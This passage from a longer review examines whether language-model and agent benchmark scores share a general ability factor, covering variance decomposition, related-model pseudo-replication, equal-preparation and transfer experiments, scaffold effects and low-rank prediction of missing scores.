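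The test for local dependence shows which questions are linked but not why. Near-duplicate questions, a shared format and a shared topic would all have the same effect. In agent benchmarks, a broken tool call can fail any task, so it is important to record why a run failed before interpreting a general factor as general competence.

### Model size and contributors

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the benchmark and from each of three characteristics of the model: its architecture, the contributor who submitted it, and its deployment type, such as whether it had chat training.

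| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (some are harder than others) | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these three model characteristics | 12.5% |
| Combinations that include the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

These shares also give a rough estimate of the correlation between benchmarks. The difficulty of a benchmark is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the correlation, and excluding it leaves 57% of the variance. Contributor, architecture, deployment type and their combinations raise or lower a model's scores on all six benchmarks, and together they make up 27.2%. The correlation is then about 27.2 / 57 = 0.48 if the remainder is specific to single benchmarks, and up to 42.2 / 57 = 0.74 if the remainder is also shared. Some of the remainder is probably shared, because it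 includes differences in size between otherwise similar models. This range is compatible with both the human average of 0.45 to 0.50 and Epoch AI's median of 0.73.

"Contributor" combines the Hugging Face account with whether the model and its base model are still available. It also stands in for unrecorded differences in training data and methods, so it reflects more than the submitter's skill. Its share is larger than that of architecture however finely the researchers define the categories. Adjusting for contributor and deployment type leaves the overall order of the models mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.86 between adjusted and original ranks, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stays there.

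Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance to model size, but the average effect of size accounts for only 13.5%, or 26% after removing differences in benchmark difficulty. The 40% figure also includes variation in the effect of size between benchmarks, contributors and architectures. This variation is considerable, with a standard deviation equal to 94% of the average effect. Part of the variance it adds would remain even if every model had seven billion parameters, because of how the formula combines the effect with a model's size, so 40% is a generous estimate of how much size matters.

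Model size has a much more consistent relationship with the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with an increase of 1.05 on the factor's scale, and this estimate barely changes across samples of questions. The MMLU-Pro factor also rises by 0.52, which makes sense if larger models store more facts. For the other five specific factors, the change is between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models therefore seem to do better on reasoning tests mainly because they score higher on the general factor.

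This fits the idea that scale is the common cause, although developers of large models may also have better data and methods.

### Benchmarks that post-training moves in opposite directions

A change that raised or lowered a single ability would move every benchmark in the same direction. In the leaderboard data, post-training does not. These are the estimated effects on the general factor and on the parts specific to IFEval and MuSR:

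| Characteristic of the model | General factor | IFEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chat template | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 |
| Chat training | −1.05 | −0.84 | +0.52 |
| Merged from other models | −0.65 | −0.79 | +0.41 |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 | −0.86 | +0.70 |

A chat template is the fixed layout for requests to an instruction-tuned model. Models that use one are much better at following instructions, and worse at MuSR's loosely structured reasoning, than their general ability predicts. The two factors change in opposite directions in every row of the table. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may weaken this kind of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues had already suspected that improving one ability might impair another.

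The gain on IFEval is well established, with a stability of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss on MuSR is less certain, with a stability of only 0.47, and the MuSR factor is among those that small samples of questions measure badly. The template also changes the text the model receives, so some of the loss could come from how the leaderboard runs the test. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, an experiment would have to train copies of one base model with and without it and test them in the same format. Still, the IFEval result alone shows that developers can greatly change one kind of performance without a matching change in the general factor.

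### Thousands of models, far fewer independent subjects

Factor analysis of people treats each person as a separate observation, but many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes (copies trained a little further) of the same few base models. Others are merges of existing models or versions compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A fine-tune inherits most of its base model's abilities, so 40 fine-tunes of one model provide much less evidence than 40 models trained from scratch.

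For groups of m related models, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be as informative about an average:

effective number = number of models / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of variance that comes from differences between groups. Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries, with 40 versions of each of 100 base models, and the base model accounts for 80% of the variance. The effective number is then 4,000 / 32.2, or about 124.

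Related models can also distort the correlations themselves. If a leaderboard consisted of slight variations on two base models, almost any two benchmarks would correlate near 1 or −1, depending on whether the same base model was better at both. With a few dozen base models the problem is milder, but if a popular one happens to be strong in two unrelated subjects, its many variants can still make those subjects look connected.

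Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. They adjust for contributors when they divide up the variance and when they estimate the effects of size and post-training, but not when they compare the six structures. Adjusting for contributors is also incomplete, because different people often fine-tune the same base model. A factor analysis of 4,000 models is therefore less precise than it appears. The researchers repeatedly sample questions, which tests whether a result depends on the questions but not whether it depends on the models.

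Analysing only independently trained models would avoid the problem but leave a much smaller sample. Krakauer comes close to this by using major releases from seven organisations.

### Does the factor survive among contemporaries?

Most of these collections pool old and new models, or small and large ones, and this mixing can itself produce a general factor. Krakauer tries to separate this effect from correlation among models of the same period. His score matrix covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with 42% of its cells filled. Eight of the benchmarks share enough models for him to compare every pair. All 28 correlations are positive, with a mean of 0.82.

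He then divides the models into four periods and analyses four benchmarks in each: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

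Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while every developer was scaling up the same approach, and fell once they began to specialise in long chains of reasoning, tools and code. The samples are too small to support this conclusion. Three models can produce at most two components, so the larger always has at least half the variance. With random scores for three models on four benchmarks, the larger component's share averages about 72% and reaches 79% about a quarter of the time. For four models, the average is somewhere between 50% and 71%, so the last period's 64% is not evidence of a general factor. The mean correlations are a little more informative because they depend on the sign of the correlations. Random scores would give a mean of 0.72 or more over three models about 3% of the time, and 0.43 or more over four models about 6% of the time.

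Krakauer checked the two middle periods by shuffling the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times, which removes any relationship between benchmarks. The four benchmarks have a total variance of 4. In the second period, the first component accounts for 3.66 of it, while 95% of the shuffled tables gave less than 2.44. In the third period, it accounts for 3.21, while 95% of the shuffled tables gave less than 2.56. Adding GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark gave the same result in both periods. A general factor therefore exists among models released within six months to a year of each other, which counts against the view that it only reflects progress over time.

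The same checks never support a second component. Krakauer reports second eigenvalues above 1, a common rule-of-thumb cutoff for a real factor, in the first and last periods. But he did not test the first period, and he says that four models are too few to test the last. The first period's figure, 1.24, also seems to be on the wrong scale. If the larger of two components accounts for 79% of a total variance of 4, the other can account for at most 0.84.

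These results don't show that the factor weakened, because shuffling tests whether a factor is present in each period, not whether it differs between them. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 over eight models has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 over seven models has an interval of −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging six pairs narrows the uncertainty only a little, because they all involve the same models. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size between two correlations would require about 56 independent models in each period. Krakauer also tested for a turning point as he added models one by one, and found one in early 2024. But each step reuses nearly all the earlier models, and he acknowledges that the test can't separate a trend over time from a change in structure.

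In his other approach, he keeps all 19 models that have scores on the five benchmarks and removes the trend over time. For each benchmark, he fits a straight line through scores and release dates and analyses how far each model lies above or below it. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After he removes the trend, all ten correlations are still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component's share falls from 90% to 77%. With a trend share of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.71 among models released around the same time, the range formula gives a pooled correlation of 0.88, which is about what a 90% share for the first component implies with five benchmarks.

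This is the best evidence here that the correlations reflect more than a trend over time, though 0.71 is probably too high for models that are alike in other respects. Progress on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed an S-shaped curve in Krakauer's own data, so subtracting a straight-line trend doesn't remove all of it. Models of the same age also differ greatly in compute. On his scale of general ability, where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest 100, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58, though both belong to the second period. Adjusting for date doesn't remove a gap like that. It is still unknown whether the factor would appear among models of the same age and similar compute.

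Krakauer also removes the first component, which represents the general factor, and correlates the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations become negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks equally makes each model's residuals sum to zero. If the residuals also have equal variance across benchmarks, their mean correlation must be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities. The average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs. Correlations far from this average may still reflect real relationships between individual benchmarks. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which may reflect narrower abilities. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond is unstable, falling from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13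 in the third.

### Do abler systems have a weaker general factor?

Krakauer's account resembles Spearman's finding that test scores correlate less among more able people, which psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If this pattern held for AI, a general factor would weaken as systems improved, and a single score would describe the best models less well than the others.

Hernández-Orallo tested the law on the 23 game-playing programs from the 2015 competition by checking whether tasks correlate more strongly among the more able or the less able programs. He repeated the test in an artificial setting where simple programs interact with patterns that evolve by fixed rules. He did not find the law in either case, but the data did not clearly support the opposite law either, and he called for more experiments. The average correlation between game levels was only about 0.1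 and could not fall much further, so this is weak evidence about language models, whose benchmarks correlate much more strongly.

Benchmarks that are too easy can also produce the pattern the law predicts. Suppose that true ability correlates at 0.9 across two benchmarks, and that each score includes random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 100/104 = 0.87. If the best models bunch near the maximum and the standard deviation of their true scores is only 2 points, the observed correlation falls to 0.9 × 4/8 = 0.45, even though true ability still correlates at 0.9. By late 2024, the strongest models were close to the maximum on several of Krakauer's benchmarks, which could explain part of the drop in his last period. A fair test would use tasks on which scores vary as much among the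 stronger models as among the weaker ones.

### Agent tasks in the factor studies

The most detailed of these analyses contain no agent tasks. Every benchmark in Hardy and colleagues' study requires a single reply, as do the tests of knowledge and reasoning that Ilić and Gignac used. Krakauer's matrix includes SWE-bench Verified, but only 21% of his models have a score on it, and he leaves it out of every set of benchmarks from which he extracts components. Ruan and colleagues predicted results on agent benchmarks but did not include those benchmarks in their space of capabilities. Hernández-Orallo's programs acted in an environment but have little in common with current agents. Haznitrama and colleagues' box-opening test takes many turns, as does their card-sorting test, in which the model has to work out a hidden rule from feedback. Both tests are closer to agent work, though they require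 no software tools.

Krakauer sees the omission as a flaw in the general factor itself. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. He thinks researchers should measure the model together with its tools, and that a factor from closed-book tests may describe that combination poorly.

The general factor in these studies therefore mainly reflects performance on question answering. Agent benchmarks also share a good deal of variance (*Agent Evaluation Reliability* implies a correlation of about 0.69), but it may come from a different factor. Differences in tool use and error recovery could make scores on agent tasks correlate without affecting GPQA scores. Epoch AI's second component, which contrasts office work and computer use with mathematics and vision, is weak evidence of such a division.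 To test it properly, researchers would need to run the same independently trained models on both kinds of benchmark and compare a one-factor structure with one that gives agent tasks their own factor.

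## Evidence from changing the training or the scaffold

Finished models differ in size, age, training text and budget, but an experiment can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. If a single ability drives every score, raising it by training on coding should also improve browsing and mathematics. That wider improvement should not appear if developers have to train each skill separately.

The correlations suggest how much transfer to expect. When two tasks correlate at 0.7 across models, a model one standard deviation above average on the first is typically 0.7 standard deviations above average on the second. If training changed a model in the same way that models already differ from each other, a gain on the first task would therefore come with a gain about 70% as large on the second, measured in standard deviations.

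A failure to transfer is weaker evidence about general ability than a success. People who practise one kind of IQ puzzle get better at it without getting much better at anything else. This doesn't show that they lack a general ability, since practice may not raise it. Narrow training may likewise fail to raise a model's general ability. A stronger test would change the suspected common cause, such as the amount of computation in pretraining.

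### Giving every model the same preparation

Models are unequally prepared for a benchmark because some developers train on material that resembles the test and others don't. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of this difference in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 open models from six families, none much larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with training examples. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of language understanding, common sense, science, medicine or mathematics.

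For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same examples for five passes at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then scored that version on the test. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks − share in opposite orders

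The average Kendall's τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, two benchmarks now ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. (For normally distributed scores, these values of τ correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93.) Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The biggest change was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

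The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting matrix "essentially rank one", meaning that each score's difference from its benchmark's average is approximately one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark. They conclude that models differ mainly in a single "potential", which is what they can achieve after equal preparation.

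Fine-tuning the models to prepare them equally raised the correlations between benchmarks. This counts against the idea that benchmarks correlate because some developers prepare their models for all of them, since equal preparation would then have lowered the correlations. Unequal preparation had instead been hiding some of the agreement between benchmarks. Shared pretraining text could still be a cause, because a short course of fine-tuning can't equalise what models learned from trillions of words.

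The pooled figures also depend heavily on the range of models, the largest of which has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Agreement is much lower among models of similar size:

| Models compared | τ when tested directly | τ after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
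| Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion) | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family (6 to 9 billion) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The last two rows suggest that compute is the main source of the common factor. The eight Pythia models learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text, but the largest used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. After equal preparation, their ranking is almost identical across benchmarks. The Yi models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, and their ranking still varies between benchmarks. Because the Pythia models differ in size but not in text, comparing them is close to an experiment on the effect of compute. More compute raised scores on nearly every benchmark, but the comparison doesn't show whether it improved one capacity or many.

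Two results suggest that the fine-tuning itself did not make the rankings alike. Zhang and colleagues found that how well the base models predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning already matched their later rankings, with a τ of 0.78. This is limited evidence, because both measures improve with model size. Stronger evidence is that putting five worked examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model, raised agreement from 0.52 to 0.61.

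Their choice of benchmarks probably made the rankings agree a little more. They dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and a sixth because its ranking correlated negatively with 23 of the other 24. They blame the negative correlations on an odd prompt. Someone looking for a positive manifold should be wary of removing the one test that breaks it, even for a good reason.

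The bigger limitation is that none of these tests involves tools or a series of actions, and none of the models is close to the frontier. Some commercial developers also make fine-tuning difficult. A potential shared by small models on static tests may not extend to frontier agents.

Equal preparation is also hard to define. In one check, a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset used to prepare it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid choosing a dataset by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They first train the model on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often.

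Wang and Heckel gave the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions had beaten the base model by 27 points on average. After the shared training, the gap almost vanished, although versions trained on the output of a much stronger model kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel infer that most of the original gap reflected familiarity with the task. But the shared training may have taught the base model what the other versions had already learned.

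### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

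| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
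| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on every other test, which suggests a general improvement, but the gains ranged from 0.8 points on IFEval to 54.7 on ACPBench. ACPBench accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. Base models have had little practice at giving answers in the required form, which may partly explain the base model's very low scores on ACPBench and CoQA. Mathematics training would help with this. Excluding ACPBench, the average gain on the non-mathematical reasoning tests was 9.5 points with reinforcement learning and 0.9 with imitation.

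The losses from imitation are harder to explain by a single ability, because the model's mathematics score rose by 22 points while its score for following instructions fell by 27. A model could still have a general ability if imitation damaged the way it responds to other kinds of request, but then its scores would depend on at least two things. The leaderboard data also suggests this, since post-training moved benchmarks in opposite directions.

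Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred the gains to other fields, though models trained by reinforcement learning transferred them better than those trained by imitation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that mathematics-only training by either method made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning, although reinforcement learning did less harm.

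### Training in one agent environment

Agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model in one environment and run it in another. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text-based environments. The agent does household chores in ALFWorld, searches an online shop for a product in WebShop, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and carries out laboratory tasks in SciWorld.

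The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first gave it some training in WebShop, then had it imitate expert runs in SciWorld and its own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the resulting model in each environment. The first row below gives the success rate before reinforcement learning, in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

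| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the start | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Change after training in ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| Change after training in WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Change after training in Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| Change after training in SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

The copies gained an average of 36 points in the environments where they had trained and lost about 4 points in the others. Training on ALFWorld did not raise scores on SciWorld, or the reverse, even though both involve similar handling of objects. When training started from the model as it was before the imitation stage, scores in other environments fell in four of six cases, by as much as 19 points, and rose by 1.5 points or less in the other two.

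Training in one environment seems to hurt performance in others partly because the agent learns habits tied to that environment's wording. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the agent's observations during training, its performance in other environments usually fell less. But it rose above its starting level in only one of 15 comparisons.

These results show how much a correlation can depend on developers' choices. Across the four specialised copies, every pair of environments correlates negatively, at −0.33 on average, because each copy is good at only one environment. If instead half of developers trained their models in all four environments and kept every gain, while the other half trained in none, every pair would correlate at 1.

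The model was small and trained for only 150 steps in one environment at a time. Larger models may transfer more, and training in many environments together may prevent the losses. The experiment shows that a developer can raise agent skills separately, but it doesn't show that frontier developers have to raise them that way.

### Changing the scaffold around a fixed model

Researchers can vary the scaffold without retraining the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On two benchmarks, they compared a purpose-built scaffold with a general one across 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The purpose-built scaffold scored higher in 9 of the 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of the 12 on a small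 version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent comparison. It tests five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. To see how much the scaffold matters, one can split the variation in scores, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical agents, into the model's average effect, the scaffold's average effect, and an interaction, which is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The shares below are calculated from Li and colleagues' published scores, which count one run per task, so chance can't be separated from the interaction.

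| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, three strongest models only | 48% | 11% | 41% |

The choice of model explains most of the variation in scores on Terminal-Bench 4 because the models are so far apart, with DeepSeek V4 Pro solving 3 to 10% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 49 to 60%. Among the three strongest models, the model's share of the variation falls to about half. The range of models tested may therefore explain why studies disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Shi and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold, but their models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. *What Does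 a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one benchmark where five scaffolds differ by 4.9 points and twelve models by 16.8, and another study where five scaffolds differ by 27.4 points with the model fixed. In the second study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score can reflect poor integration rather than poor ability.

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in the OpenHands scaffold but lost to it by 30 in PI, a much simpler one. With 63 tasks, an 8-point lead could easily be chance. The 38-point swing is about three times its standard error, but it is the largest in the study, so it is probably somewhat exaggerated. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5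 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found less conclusive evidence. In its test of banking rules, one model ranked first of four in one scaffold and last in another, but the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, and the evidence for an interaction between model and scaffold fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Interactions of this size are a problem for Ge and colleagues' assumption that a model's ability and a scaffold's ability simply add up. The evidence is mixed on whether these interactions matter only for weak models. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, reports a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its sensitivity to the scaffold on one measure of success, but +0.16 when only full marks count as success.

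### How one scaffold can make tasks correlate

Li and colleagues' results for Kimi K3 show how a shared scaffold can make unrelated tasks correlate when one model works badly with it. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it stopped 55 runs for this reason. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit command without the required content. Almost all of these runs scored zero.

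In OpenHands, Kimi came last of the five models on both TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. In openJiuwen, which suited it better, it came third on TUA-Bench and second on ALE-CLI. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.87 across the five models in OpenHands, but at only 0.52 without Kimi. Five models are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but it is clear enough that a fault in one kind of tool call lowered Kimi's scores on different kinds of work.

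The openJiuwen scaffold had the highest average on all three benchmarks, so models run in it would tend to have an advantage on each of them if a leaderboard mixed scaffolds. Part of that advantage may come from the set-up, because Li and colleagues built the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework and, on two benchmarks, had it remind the model how much time was left.

In logs from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Obstacles that only some models can get past make tasks correlate, as the shared bottleneck does in process overlap theory.

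Skills learned in training can also depend on the scaffold. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. In another experiment they cite, reinforcement learning improved a model by 22.6 points in one scaffold but only 0.6 in another.

### How the explanations fare

The transfer experiments contradict the strictest version of the common-cause explanation, in which developers can improve one skill only by improving them all. They are consistent with a looser version, in which pretraining compute raises a shared capacity and later training can add or damage particular skills. This version would account for both the Pythia results and the specialised agents, and it resembles the bifactor structure.

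Liu and colleagues' results most strongly support the explanation that developers invest in each skill separately, because large gains in one environment came with no benefit elsewhere. Train-before-test seems to suggest the opposite, since benchmarks agreed more once models were equally prepared. The two findings may be compatible if static tests depend mostly on pretraining, which improves many things at once, while agent skills depend more on later training in particular environments. Correlations between agent benchmarks would then reflect developers' budgets more than correlations between static tests do.

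The evidence on overlapping skills is mixed. Mathematics and coding both require long chains of reasoning, which may explain why reinforcement learning on one improved the other, but overlapping skills should also have produced transfer between ALFWorld and SciWorld. The evidence fits mutualism less well, because if skills help one another grow, improving one should not make others decline. However, these training runs were short, and none of the studies followed two skills as they developed through pretraining.

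An agent version of train-before-test would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give models of similar compute the same practice in several environments, run each model in several scaffolds, and compare the rankings on new tasks. If the models still ranked in the same order across tasks and scaffolds, neither unequal practice nor a badly matched scaffold could be the reason. If the correlations largely disappeared, differences in compute, practice or scaffolds would explain the original correlations better than a general ability that varies among otherwise similar agents.

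## Evidence from predicting results on new tasks

If agents differ mainly in one general ability, their results on familiar tests should predict their results on new ones. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent can try it on only a few tasks and has to guess about the rest. How hard that guess is depends on what has to be predicted, as a one-factor model of scores shows:

score = benchmark's average + loading × model's ability + remainder

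| What to predict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A missing score on a benchmark that other models have taken | The model's ability, estimated from its other scores. The other models' scores reveal the benchmark's average and loading |
| The ranking of models on a new benchmark | A positive loading on the same ability, and small remainders |
| The scores that models reach on a new benchmark | All of this, plus the new benchmark's average, which correlations leave out |

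Even a high correlation between two benchmarks leaves a lot of uncertainty in predicting scores on one from the other. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation r, a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of model pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. The typical prediction error is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average.

| Correlation | Pairs in the same order | Error left, compared with guessing the average |
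|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 44% |

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At that correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark reduces the error in predicting its score on another by only about a quarter. Combining scores from several benchmarks can reduce the error further.

### Filling gaps in a table of known benchmarks

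*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, from Microsoft Research, predicts the missing scores in its table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, where less than a quarter of the cells are filled. Most of the scores come from developers' own announcements and reports, and 26 of the benchmarks test agents or tool use. The method, called BenchPress, has five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 68%.
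2. Standardise the scores on each benchmark.
3. Predict each cell from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark.
4. Estimate these numbers from the known scores. Hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed and fit the models' numbers by regression, then do the reverse, and repeat. A penalty keeps the numbers small where there are few scores.
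5. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

Suppose a model usually scores one standard deviation above average, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark's are 0.2 and 1.0. Multiplying each of the model's numbers by the benchmark's matching number and adding the results gives a correction of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the model should score 0.7 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If that average is 50% and the standard deviation is one unit on the converted scale, the predicted score is 67%. Without the correction, it would be 73%.

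When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them this way, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Comparing this method with simpler ones shows how much a model's overall level contributes to the predictions. The errors below are percentages of the true score.

| Prediction based on | Median error |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | 15.6% |
| The benchmark's average and the model's overall level | 11.8% |
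| One factor | 10.1% |
| Two factors | 8.5% |
| BenchPress (averages and two factors) | 7.8% |

A model's overall level accounts for about half of the total improvement in prediction, and a single factor accounts for about 70%. These shares are rough because the methods differ in more than the number of factors, but they suggest that one number captures most of what is predictable and that models' particular strengths account for a good part of the rest.

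The researchers call the table "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. When they tried different numbers of factors, two gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Two factors also explain 91% to 98% of the variance in blocks of the table with no missing scores, but these blocks are small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. Six models can differ along at most five components, and in a block of random scores that size, the largest two would explain about two-thirds of the variance.

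The number of factors that predicts best may differ from the number of abilities. The average model has only 31 scores, which may be too few to estimate a real third ability well enough to improve the predictions. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's scores from older models. Two factors still predicted best on the converted scale, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on raw scores.

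All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor in the same direction. This factor separates models as far apart as Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-5.5, so it may largely reflect the range of models. The second factor has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and agentic web research at the other, but Epoch AI's second component put agent tasks and mathematics at opposite ends. The first, general factor is therefore much more consistent across the two studies than the second.

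In an experiment that is more informative about general ability, the researchers took 43 benchmarks, removed every other benchmark in the same category as each one, and predicted the hidden scores again. The error did not change significantly, so a model's mathematics results, for example, may be about as predictable without other mathematics tests. The error did increase when they removed every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more. Results in one subject therefore help predict results in others, as a general ability would imply, but a shared trend over time or differences in model size would have the same effect.

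The researchers also found that almost every benchmark has at least one close match, with a median correlation of 0.97 between a benchmark and its best match. Chance can inflate this figure, because some pairs share only five models and each best match is picked from many candidates. If someone compared a benchmark with 100 unrelated ones, using five models each time, the strongest correlation would reach 0.97, positive or negative, almost half the time. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only over five frontier models. The researchers warn against concluding that performance on one predicts performance on the other.

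BenchPress correctly orders 84% of model pairs on a known benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose scores differ by at least five points. It is less reliable at identifying the best models. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth includes 72% of the models that are actually in the top tenth.

To imitate real use, the researchers also predicted the scores of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only earlier models' scores and a few of each new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is too low because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so revealing ten makes almost half its errors zero, and its median error is 0.5 points. These zeros affect the median less for models with many scores. With ten revealed, the median error was 4.2 points for GPT-5, which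 has 67 scores, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79.

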